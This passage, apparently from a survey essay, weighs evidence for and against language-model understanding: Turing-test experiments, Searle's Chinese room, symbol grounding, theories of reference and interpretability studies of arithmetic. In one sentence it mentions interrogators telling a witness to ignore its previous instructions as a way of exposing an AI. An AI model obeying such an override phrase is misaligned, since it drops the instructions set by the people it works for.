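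These readers could not ask the author anything, so the experiment supports the first step of the inference, that the text is fluent, but not the third. News reports also follow strong conventions, and a reader who doesn't know the facts has few ways to spot an invented one.

In August 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a harsher test in *MIT Technology Review*. They had GPT-3 continue short scenarios that call for common sense. In one, a lawyer finds that his suit trousers are stained but his bathing suit is clean and stylish, and GPT-3 had him wear the bathing suit to court. In another, a dining table is too wide for the doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among 157 items. They warned that these totals meant very little, because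 they had designed the items to be hard and had dropped those that a related system answered well. The results show that GPT-3 could make serious mistakes about ordinary objects, but they don't establish how often it would make them.

In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020), Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti compared identifying a text's author to guessing whether a person or a robot had mown a lawn. They tested GPT-3 with mathematical, semantic and ethical questions. One semantic question was how many feet fit in a shoe, which is easy for anyone who knows what shoes are for. The ethical test included a question about black people, and the reply reflected prejudices in the text GPT-3 had learned from. Floridi and Chiriatti concluded that GPT-3 was not designed to pass any of the three tests. The ethical answer is the weakest evidence about understanding, since people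 who understand what they are saying also express prejudice.

In *The Economist* in June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described nonsensical questions that he and David Bender had asked GPT-3, which answered them seriously. It gave a record time for walking across the English Channel, a date when the Golden Gate Bridge crossed Egypt for the second time, and the foods that fried eggs eat for breakfast. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 did not understand what it was saying and was unaware that it did not.

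### What prompting and later models changed

Kevin Lacker, a software engineer, had already tried this kind of test in 2020. He asked GPT-3 how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered two. Nick Cammarata, then at OpenAI, responded by adding an instruction to the prompt to answer "yo be real" to nonsense, and GPT-3 began to reject such questions. Askell's caution about GPT-3's failures applies here. In most texts a serious question has a serious answer, so GPT-3 might have answered a silly question confidently because that was the likely continuation, even if it could distinguish nonsense from serious questions.

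This is a good reply to anyone who infers from one bad answer that GPT-3 could not have done better, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-3 understood, because people notice that eggs don't eat breakfast without being warned. The warning also makes a model more likely to reject questions of every kind, so a fair test has to mix nonsense questions with odd ones that do have answers. And if failures never count because some other prompt might have worked, the claim that the model understands risks becoming impossible to test. A better test would fix the prompt in advance and count both the nonsense questions the model answers and the answerable ones it rejects.

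Later models did better. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave several of the Marcus and Davis stories to a newer version of GPT-3, which sensibly continued some that the first version had failed on. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that the progress of language models had shaken his long-held beliefs about how far away such machines were. By 2026 Millière and Buckner had reported that leading models matched or exceeded human scores on tests of graduate-level science and programming and on various professional exams.

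Success on the old items, however, is now poor evidence, because Marcus, Davis and Hofstadter published their questions, other people discussed the right answers online, and developers train new models on text from the web. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner compare this problem, known as data contamination, to a student finding the answer key on the internet. New items avoid contamination only if they differ from the old ones in more than wording. Millière and Buckner also note in their 2026 survey that small changes to the phrasing of a task can still make a model's performance collapse. They describe success on a task as evidence of competence that further evidence can overturn, and they are equally cautious about failure.

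### The three-party Turing test

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at UC San Diego, have run the best-controlled Turing tests of language models. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and judged whether it was human. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, ELIZA 22 per cent, and real humans only 67 per cent.

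Turing's own version is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Jones and Bergen (2025) used this design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. The researchers analysed 1,023 games. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator chose the machine, so 50 means people could not tell the difference.

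| System | All | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73 | 69 | 76 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56 | 45 | 65 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38 | 26 | 47 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36 | 28 | 42 |
| ELIZA | 23 | 18 | 27 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21 | 17 | 25 |

The persona told GPT-4.5 to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, mostly writes fewer than five words at a time, leaves out full stops and doesn't pretend to know much. With it, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than the real people it was competing with. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would be right no more than 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 met that threshold even without the persona, as interrogators picked out the human 64 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent against ELIZA.

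ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, was included in the experiment to check that interrogators were paying attention. Its low score shows that most were, but it still did about as well as GPT-4o. Some of the people who judged ELIZA to be human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, because they expected an AI to behave like current chatbots.

The persona's effect is a bigger problem for reading the score as a measure of understanding. The instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its parameters, partly by telling it to hide what it knew. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. One of their more reliable reasons for picking a witness as the human was that the witness did not know something. Jones and Bergen accordingly describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a system is, not a direct measure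 of intelligence.

Jones and Bergen don't think that tricks of style explain the whole result, because to win a game a machine must seem more human than an actual person who is trying to seem human. This is a fair point about five-minute conversations, but the typical game contained only eight messages, and a human witness who says little is easier for the machine to beat. Jones and Bergen suggest longer tests and expert interrogators, who might also learn the methods that worked best, such as saying something strange or telling the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey describes language models as reliably passing "short controlled Turing tests", which limits the claim to tests that are both short and controlled.

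A few months before these results, Rapaport described three claims that cannot all be true: whatever passes the Turing test can think; current language models pass it; and current language models only stitch words together and don't think. The San Diego result makes the second claim harder to deny, at least for the five-minute version of the test. Anyone who accepts that claim must reject the first or the third. Block gave a reason to reject the first as a universal rule, but that doesn't establish the third, since a system may pass the test and also think. Rapaport thinks that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a model to be intelligent, because their belief determines how far they trust what it writes.

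### Why learning from human text weakens the evidence

Turing expected that sensible answers about a sonnet would be hard to explain away. In 1950 they would have been, because no machine could produce them by simpler means. Today's models have learned from a vast quantity of text in which critics, teachers and students discuss that same sonnet and why Shakespeare chose a summer's day. A model that understands poetry would probably give a good answer, but so would one that has learned what people usually say about this poem. A good answer is therefore more likely without understanding than it was in 1950, so by Bayes's theorem it raises the odds of understanding much less.

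A language model's text owes much of its good sense to the people who wrote the training text, just as the moves of the chess player who copies grandmasters owe theirs to his opponents. But he passes on each move unchanged, while language models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text. Millière and Buckner make this point against the idea that the models are literal Blockheads. People also learn most of what they say about sonnets from others. Block wrote that if engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would belong to it and not to them, just as ours is our own although our parents did much to produce it.

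The evidence for understanding therefore depends on how much a model can do with what it has taken from human writers. Millière and Buckner propose treating the idea that a language model is a mere Blockhead as a null hypothesis, the default explanation that researchers keep until evidence rules it out. A fluent paragraph on a familiar subject is weak evidence against it, but tests on unfamiliar problems and studies of the model's inner workings can provide stronger evidence.

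## Whether symbols and text alone can carry meaning

Searle's Chinese room is the best-known argument that running a program is never enough for understanding, whatever the program or its input. Some critics of language models argue more narrowly that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, and leave open whether a machine that could also see and act might do so.

### The Chinese room

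In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If you ask people whether he ate it, they say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a description of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) called this view strong AI. He did not object to weak AI, which treats programs only as tools for studying the mind.

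Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules identify the Chinese symbols only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands out answers. The rules are so good that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands the English and none of the Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running these rules would do, Searle concluded that the computer would not understand Chinese either.

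The argument does not depend on the choice of Chinese, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) criticises as a sign of Western bias. Anatoly Dneprov's short story "The Game" had made much the same point in 1961 with a stadium full of people who together translate a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows.

In *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it* (2020), the computer scientist Mark Bishop sets out the argument supported by the Chinese room. Syntax here means the rules for handling symbols by their form, and semantics means what the symbols stand for.

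1. Syntax is not sufficient for semantics.
2. Programs are formal, so all they have is syntax.
3. Minds have content, which is a matter of semantics.
4. So programs are not minds.

The Chinese room is meant to support the first premise. The premises imply that running a program is never enough to produce a mind, but they don't rule out machines that think in some other way. Searle held that brains are machines and that an artificial brain with the same causal powers would also think. He allowed that Martians might think with brains made of different materials.

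### The systems reply

Searle answered six replies, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* still organises its discussion around them. The systems reply accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but holds that the whole system does, which includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols. Searle responded by imagining that the man memorises everything, does all the calculations in his head and works outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, who still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't understand it either.

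This last step is weak, because a part can do things that the whole does not. A cell in a man's body can divide without the man dividing. Perhaps the memorised program forms a second system inside the man, which understands Chinese although he doesn't. Searle objected that the Chinese system knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But that is what the man knows, and the dispute is about whether the system he is running knows more.

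Searle fairly objected that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good, and he devised his example to question whether good answers are enough. The Chinese room shows that someone can carry out a program without understanding what it is about, but not that nothing produced by carrying it out could understand. A functionalist who already believes such understanding is possible therefore has no reason to give up that belief.

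Bishop supports Searle with the example of a joke told in Chinese. The man in the room may return a suitable response, but he won't find the joke funny, though he would in English. The example again describes the man, not the system. It also changes the subject from what the symbols mean to what it feels like to grasp them. That feeling is closer to Penrose's notion of understanding than to the ability to answer questions.

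### Robots and simulated brains

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Searle answered by putting the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and still sees only shapes. Searle also pointed out that the reply gives up strong AI, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He was right about that, since running the program is not enough if the robot understands only because of its connections to things.

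But the man's ignorance doesn't settle whether those connections give the symbols meaning. A cell in someone's visual system doesn't know that its signals come from an eye, yet the person still sees. So even if the robot reply fails as a defence of strong AI, it may still be right that a computer-controlled robot could understand.

The brain-simulator reply proposes a program that simulates every firing of the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads the story. Searle answered by replacing the neurons with water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and having the man open and close the valves according to the rulebook. The correct answers come out, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He thought the simulation copied the pattern of the firings but left out the brain's power to produce thoughts that are about something, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't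 get anyone wet.

A simulation of rain gets nothing wet, but a program that simulates an adding machine really does add. Whether simulated understanding is understanding depends on whether understanding is more like rain or more like addition. Searle treated it as a biological process that depends on particular materials, like photosynthesis or milk production. He didn't identify which properties of neurons matter, and considered that an empirical question. Until someone answers it, his view gives no independent way to check whether a machine has those properties.

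In this answer, Searle accepts, as Penrose does not, that a computer can simulate the formal features of any process, including everything the neurons do. A simulated Chinese speaker would write exactly what the real one writes. Searle's argument therefore doesn't need a non-computable step in the brain, and Penrose is wrong if this concession is correct.

### A rulebook of learned numbers

For GPT-3, the rulebook would be a list of its 175 billion parameters with instructions for multiplying and adding them. At 500 numbers to a page, the list would fill about a million books. Each token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a man who did one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to produce one token.

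None of this affects the premise that programs are formal. Searle said that his argument applied to any Turing machine, and multiplying numbers by rule requires no more knowledge of Chinese than matching shapes. Long before GPT-3, philosophers had also denied that statistical knowledge of a language is a form of understanding. Peter Winch wrote in 1958 that understanding Chinese does not mean having a firm grasp of how probable its words are.

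The numbers do affect how far we can rely on the example. Searle thought it absurd that a man who doesn't understand Chinese could, together with some "bits of paper", form something that does. He was judging a case we can picture, and nobody can picture one that involves a million books and 11,000 years a word. People are also poor at imagining how billions of neurons, none of which understands anything, make up someone who does.

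Learning makes a further difference. Schank's colleagues wrote the restaurant script and knew what each symbol in it stood for, so Searle naturally located the meaning in the minds of the programmers and users. GPT-3's numbers came instead from an automatic procedure applied to text written by people who had eaten in restaurants, and its programmers cannot simply read off what a given number contributes. Searle could answer that a program is formal however it came about. But for anyone who thinks that a symbol's meaning depends partly on its history, this indirect connection to restaurants matters.

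### Whether computation depends on an observer

Searle had another objection to the systems reply. If taking in and giving out symbols according to a program is enough for understanding, then his stomach might understand too, since someone could describe its digestion as information processing. He developed this idea into a separate argument in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). There he argued that a wall has mass independently of any observer, but computes only if someone assigns symbols to its physical states. With a suitable assignment, he claimed, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its molecules' movements matched the program's structure. If he was right, computation is not a natural feature of the brain, and so cannot explain how the brain understands.

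Bishop's related argument, which he calls Dancing with Pixies, builds on work by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. It starts from a simple machine that Turing described. Its one arm moves one step at each clock tick, from state Q1 to Q2 to Q3 and then back to Q1. When a brake is on, the arm stays where it is. Suppose the brake is on for the first tick and off for the next four. The table matches the machine's states with the readings of a counter that goes up by one at each tick.

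| Counter reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State assigned to it | Q1 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q1 | Q2 |

Under this assignment the counter goes through the same series of states as the machine. Putnam argues that a rock would work too, because its physical state keeps changing without repeating. Bishop then imagines recording all the input that a supposedly conscious robot receives over some period while running its program. Once we know the input, we can assign the robot's states to the rock's states in the same way. So if going through those states were enough for consciousness, the rock would be conscious too, and so would almost everything else. Bishop finds this absurd and concludes that no program is enough for sensation. He relies on the Chinese room for the parallel conclusion about understanding.

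The main reply, which Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that running a program also involves being disposed to respond correctly to inputs the machine never receives. If the brake had been on for the third tick as well, Turing's machine would have stayed in Q2, while the counter would have gone on to 3, the reading assigned to Q3. Bishop acknowledges that a counter cannot easily stand in for a machine whose input isn't known in advance. If the brake may be on or off at each tick, 20 ticks allow over a million possible series of inputs. But in his rejoinder to Chalmers, *Counterfactuals Can't Count* (2002), Bishop denied that a machine's experience on one occasion could depend on what it would have done on another.

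Chalmers's reply refutes the claim that a wall runs WordStar. Someone must work out every step of the program by other means before they can write down the assignment for the wall, so the wall contributes nothing, and nobody could use it to type a letter. It is harder to say whether experience depends on the same dispositions. The reply also leaves part of Searle's point unanswered, because it explains what makes a computer count as running GPT-3 but not what makes any of GPT-3's symbols stand for lemons.

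### The dictionary and the octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares a system that defines its symbols only by other symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Someone who knew no English would have the same difficulty looking up "lemon" in an English dictionary. The entry might say "a sour yellow fruit", and the entry for "sour" might say "tasting like a lemon or vinegar". Every definition leads to more words, and some lead back to "lemon". Harnad argued that at least some symbols must be connected to something outside language, through perception or action. His view is more hopeful than Searle's, because an engineer could try to supply that connection.

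The linguist Emily Bender later replaced the dictionary with the National Library of Thailand. Someone who knows no Thai may read every book in it except those that contain pictures or other languages. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) describes this case and Bender's earlier octopus test as reformulations of the Chinese room. But Searle starts with a finished program and denies that running it is enough for understanding, whereas the library and octopus cases are about whether anyone could learn meaning from text alone.

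Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" for things like the marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. In their example, two people, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O is very good at finding statistical patterns but has never seen either island and at first knows no English. In time O learns to predict how B will reply to A. Then O cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

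O can manage small talk, having observed many similar exchanges. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how well it works. O doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but B used to greet A's inventions with remarks like "Cool idea, great job!", and A may be satisfied with that. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Praise won't help her now, and according to Bender and Koller, O can't either, because O has never connected "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. They say A would discover the deception if she survived long enough to notice it.

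They supported this by giving GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, simple sums and requests about a bear attack. It did not produce useful answers. *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, however, that the scenarios are meant as illustrations, not diagnostic tests. This distinction matters because today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They have learned from thousands of pages about bears, while O had only the messages of two islanders. If useful advice is evidence that a system has learned meaning, later models have provided some. Otherwise, the bear example adds nothing to the argument, which then depends entirely on the general claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone.

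### Meaning as a word's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject that general claim. They accept that the octopus couldn't pick out which object is a coconut, but they deny that this leaves it without meaning, because a word's meaning doesn't have to come from the things it refers to. People know what a perpetual motion machine is, although there can't be one. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see or larger than a house, and nobody learned the word by considering all these cases. We recognise stamps because we know how they relate to paying, letters and delivery. When credit cards came in, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

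Conceptual role theory holds that a word's meaning comes from how the concept behind it relates to other concepts. The role of "lemon" includes being a fruit, growing on trees, tasting sour, going into tea and making people wince. On this view, a text-only model whose internal states are related in the corresponding ways has much of the word's meaning. It lacks the parts that come from seeing and tasting lemons, but Piantadosi and Hill regard reference as one aspect of a role, which matters for some words and not others. They compare such a model to people who talked about water before anyone knew it was H₂O. The word already had meaning for those people, and chemistry later added to it.

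Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal these conceptual roles because people's concepts produced the text, just as astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. They also cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data included no zinc ions, yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where a zinc ion belongs. They think researchers can find out whether a language model has recovered human conceptual roles only by examining its internal states, not by looking at its training data or its task of predicting words.

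*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that even an account based on inference needs some contact with the world. The role of "cat" includes the step from seeing a cat to saying "this is a cat" and the step from hearing the word to doing something. Piantadosi and Hill can agree that a text-only model lacks both steps. The remaining disagreement is about whether what the model does have counts as meaning, which is partly a dispute about how to use the word "meaning".

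A more serious difficulty is that a word's role can pick out the wrong thing. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. Yet the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so if the role of "Peano" in Luke's thinking determined its reference, the word would refer to Gödel.

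### Reference from a community of speakers

The philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases by the history of words. In Kripke's simplified picture, people give someone a name, others learn it from them, and each later use refers to that person through the chain of earlier uses. Putnam added that people defer to experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when he says "beech", so he is wrong if he points to an elm and calls it a beech.

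Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. Suppose ants happen to leave a trail in the sand in the shape of Luke's sentence. The trail says nothing about Peano, because the ants have no connection to people who use his name. A model trained on the sentence that Luke read does have such a connection, because the words in its input have a history that leads back to Peano. The model doesn't need experience of Peano or true beliefs about him to refer to him, because Luke has neither and still does. Whether the model's word does refer to Peano depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave that question open.

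A thought experiment adapted from Putnam shows how the two accounts differ. In it, a distant planet is just like Earth, except that the fruit people there call "lemon" belongs to an unrelated species that looks and tastes the same. People on both planets write the same sentences, so a model trained on their text would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours. If meaning is only a matter of relations inside the model, "lemon" means the same in both. On the historical account, our model's word refers to lemons and the other model's word refers to the other fruit, even though the two models are identical.

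This kind of reference is easy to achieve, which supports the case that a model's words refer but makes it weak evidence that the model understands. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. The words in a Latin prayer refer to things even when the child reciting them doesn't know Latin. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model refers to anything by using them.

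### The argument that the output is meaningless

The philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) that language models' words mean nothing, because words have meaning only if someone produces them with suitable intentions, and language models have none. In their main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat. Most people would judge that what she said is false, so her intention must help determine what "bat" meant. If a model without intentions produces the same sentence, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about.

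They also use an example of Kripke's against the historical account. Kripke noted that if he hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is no longer referring to the emperor. To inherit the reference, a speaker has to intend to use the name as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen grant that some such intention may be necessary, but think it would have to be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without reflecting on their community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the intention can be implicit, but argue that a language model lacks even an implicit one, because its training gives it information only about which tokens tend to occur together.

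Part of their evidence for this is out of date. They write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector, or list of numbers, whether the word means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true of the input to the first layer, but Millière and Buckner explain that it was an older kind of program that had the problem of using one fixed vector per word. Models like GPT-3 use the surrounding words when processing each word, so their later layers can represent "bat" differently in a report about cricket and in one about caves.

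Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the stronger point that such differences don't determine what the vectors are about. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but entirely different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would learn the same parameters and write the same sentences. They raise a similar objection to the idea that conceptual roles fix meaning. An electronic AND gate gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high, which matches the logic of "and" if high stands for "true". But if high stands for "false", the same gate matches the logic of "or". The gate's structure is the same under both readings, so it doesn't determine which one is correct.

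This objection works against the idea that a model's internal relations are enough to fix what its words are about. It works less well against the historical account, which relies on our texts having come from English speakers and not from that other community. Mandelkern and Linzen support the historical account by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber and communicates only through a screen of text. If Izzy learned to write "Get me out of here!" and to converse normally, most people would accept that his words referred to things he had never encountered. This suggests that isolation from the world doesn't rule out reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so he may have the intentions that a language model lacks.

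Other philosophers have looked for meaning that doesn't depend on the model's intentions. A photocopy of a book has meaning even though the photocopier intends nothing. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2024) compared language models with copying devices, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye also cite Jessica Pepp (2025) for this approach. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopy keeps its meaning only because the machine preserves the author's text, whereas a language model writes new sentences. In their view, readers give these sentences an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had written them. This ersatz meaning is close to what Searle called derived intentionality. It also explains how people can learn from a chatbot that bats are mammals, even if nothing makes its word "bat" refer to the animal.

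The dispute over intentions depends on what a model's internal states represent. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker implicitly intends to say something if her thought of it explains her words. Piantadosi and Hill think that the internal states of language models cause their words in much this way. A model meets a condition very like the one its critics set if some of those states represent lemons, for example, but not if they represent only tokens. The critics infer what the states represent from how the models are built and trained, which is weaker evidence than a study of the states themselves.

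In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* still calls the field "deeply divided". *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reviews several recent sceptics, including some who draw on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that a word's meaning lies in how people use it. Bottazzi and colleagues, for example, argue that fluent models replace a shared human practice with statistical regularity. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, closer to Harnad, object that the models have no experience of the world to ground their words.

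### Models that see and act

Many current models also learn from images. If O had cameras on both islands, it could see which objects A and B call coconuts. A model that takes photographs as input can pick out the lemon in a bowl of fruit, a kind of task Piantadosi and Hill said the octopus would fail. A photograph also depends on its subject in a way that a word doesn't, since an unripe lemon looks green in a photograph but is still called a lemon. Some systems also control robots. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, takes camera images and written instructions and outputs the robot's movements as strings of tokens.

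Bender and Koller's argument doesn't apply to these systems, because it is about training on form alone. That leaves open whether images are enough to ground words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. They hold that a state is about something in the world if training selected it for keeping track of that thing, and they think people's feedback on a text-only model's answers can select states in this way.

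Searle's argument applies unchanged to models like RT-2. The model receives images as numbers, and the tokens it produces to move the robot's arm are like the symbols that the man in Searle's robot hands out without knowing what they do. Hattiangadi and Schoubye similarly observe that the design most language models share processes vectors in the same way whether they encode sentences, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. So anyone who accepts Searle's answer to the robot reply will conclude that a robot that fetches a lemon on request understands the word "lemon" no better than GPT-3 did, and that no improvement to its cameras, limbs or program would help.

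## Pattern matching and what is found inside language models

Critics who call a language model a pattern matcher may mean that it recalls its training text, that it uses surface statistics, or that it applies abstract rules, and the last of these is not a criticism. A model could answer 36 + 59 by recall, because its training text contained "36 + 59 = 95". It could use surface statistics, which are regularities in how tokens occur together. For example, a number in the thirties, a plus sign and a number in the fifties usually come before a number that begins with 8 or 9. Or it could apply an abstract rule, such as adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens, which works just as well for numbers that nobody has added before.

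A model can answer 36 + 59 correctly from recall or surface statistics without any grasp of addition, so calling it a pattern matcher in either of those senses counts against the claim that it understands. If applying an abstract rule is also pattern matching, then a mathematician who recognizes a difference of two squares is matching patterns too, and we can't tell from the label whether she understands. Searle would still deny that a rule-following model understands, but his case would rest on the Chinese room, and calling the model a pattern matcher would add nothing to it.

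The boundaries are not sharp, because a rule may work only over a certain range. In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner describe a sceptic who grants that models write new sentences but holds that they succeed by interpolation, or handling cases that resemble their training examples. If the sceptic is right, models should fail at extrapolation, or handling cases with little or nothing similar in the training text. The dispute is then about how far a model's success extends, which researchers can measure.

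### Stochastic parrots

Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the charge its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of their paper is about the energy that large models use and the prejudices in their training text, but they also described a language model as stitching together pieces of language "according to probabilistic information about how they combine", without reference to meaning. They said its text is not based on a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.

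Their position is hard to dismiss because training rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so it will favour any regularity that improves its predictions. Many regularities in text correlate with right answers without being the reason they are right. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao had found a clear case in 2019, when Google's language model BERT scored 77 per cent on a test of picking the assumption that makes an argument work, only three points below untrained people. Words such as "not" often indicated the right option. When Niven and Kao added mirror-image questions so that these words favoured neither option, BERT's best score fell to 53 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing.

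This is a good reason to distrust test scores, but it doesn't show that training can only teach a model to use surface cues. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict tokens can do nothing else. Developers usually train models further for other purposes, and the goal a system was trained on doesn't fully describe what the system does. If the best way to predict some text is to work out what produced it, training may favour a model that does so. Researchers have to examine the trained model to find out whether this has happened.

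### How GPT-3 added numbers

Arithmetic is a convenient test because the rule is exact and the number of possible problems is known. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 2,000 random problems of each type. The table shows the percentage of additions it got right, including the scores without examples in the prompt, which *a survey on GPT-3* (2022) lists.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Two digits | Three digits | Four digits | Five digits |
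|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.9 | 34.2 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| One | 99.6 | 65.5 | 14.0 | 3.5 |
| Several | 100 | 80.2 | 25.5 | 9.3 |

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and could store the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, so its perfect score on two-digit addition is weak evidence that it can calculate. There are a million sums of two numbers below 1,000. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit sums in their test and found only 17, or 0.8 per cent, yet GPT-3 answered about 80 per cent correctly. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, so they would have missed sums in tables and bills, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. GPT-3 also often failed to carry a one, which suggests an error in calculation more than a failure of memory.

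But GPT-3 had not learned the school method either. If it had worked column by column, with a fixed chance of getting each column right, its score of 80.2 per cent on three-digit sums would imply about 93 per cent accuracy per column (0.93 × 0.93 × 0.93 ≈ 0.80). It should then have got about 70 per cent of five-digit sums right, but it got only 9.3 per cent.

GPT-3 had trouble with arithmetic partly because of how it received numbers. As Millière and Buckner explain in their earlier introduction, "940" was a single token while "941" was two, "9" and "41", so the columns did not line up. According to *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, models' accuracy at arithmetic was also highly correlated with how often the numbers appeared in text, and GPT-3 could add numbers as long as 12345678 and 87654321, which people often type. The method taught in school works equally well for common and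 rare numbers. GPT-3 seems to have had a partial method that depended on familiar material, so it is not a clear example for either side.

### How a later model adds 36 and 59

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that four small open models score between 98.5 and 100 per cent on simple additions, and that they use separate pathways for different digit positions. The pathways exist even in models that read "147" as a single token, so these models must have learned to separate the digits. But a model can add well without one general method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) examined how Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, adds numbers of different lengths, and concluded that the model had not learned a general rule.

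In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the activity inside the model down into features, which are patterns of activity that occur in response to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. Two pathways run side by side:

1. One works out the rough size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and arrives at "near 92".
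2. The other works out the last digit. It combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and arrives at "ends in 5".

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model never carries a one. Its second pathway works like a table of memorised one-digit sums, which people also rely on when they use the school method. The model's method therefore combines recall with a procedure that works for many pairs of numbers.

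The same "6 plus 9" feature was also active in text that contained no written sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* that the model was completing. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model wrote 1998. A learned pattern of which digits follow plus signs could not explain this, because the model had to use what it had learned about journals to work out which numbers to add. This is evidence of an abstract rule, though the researchers acknowledged that their diagrams were partial and that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

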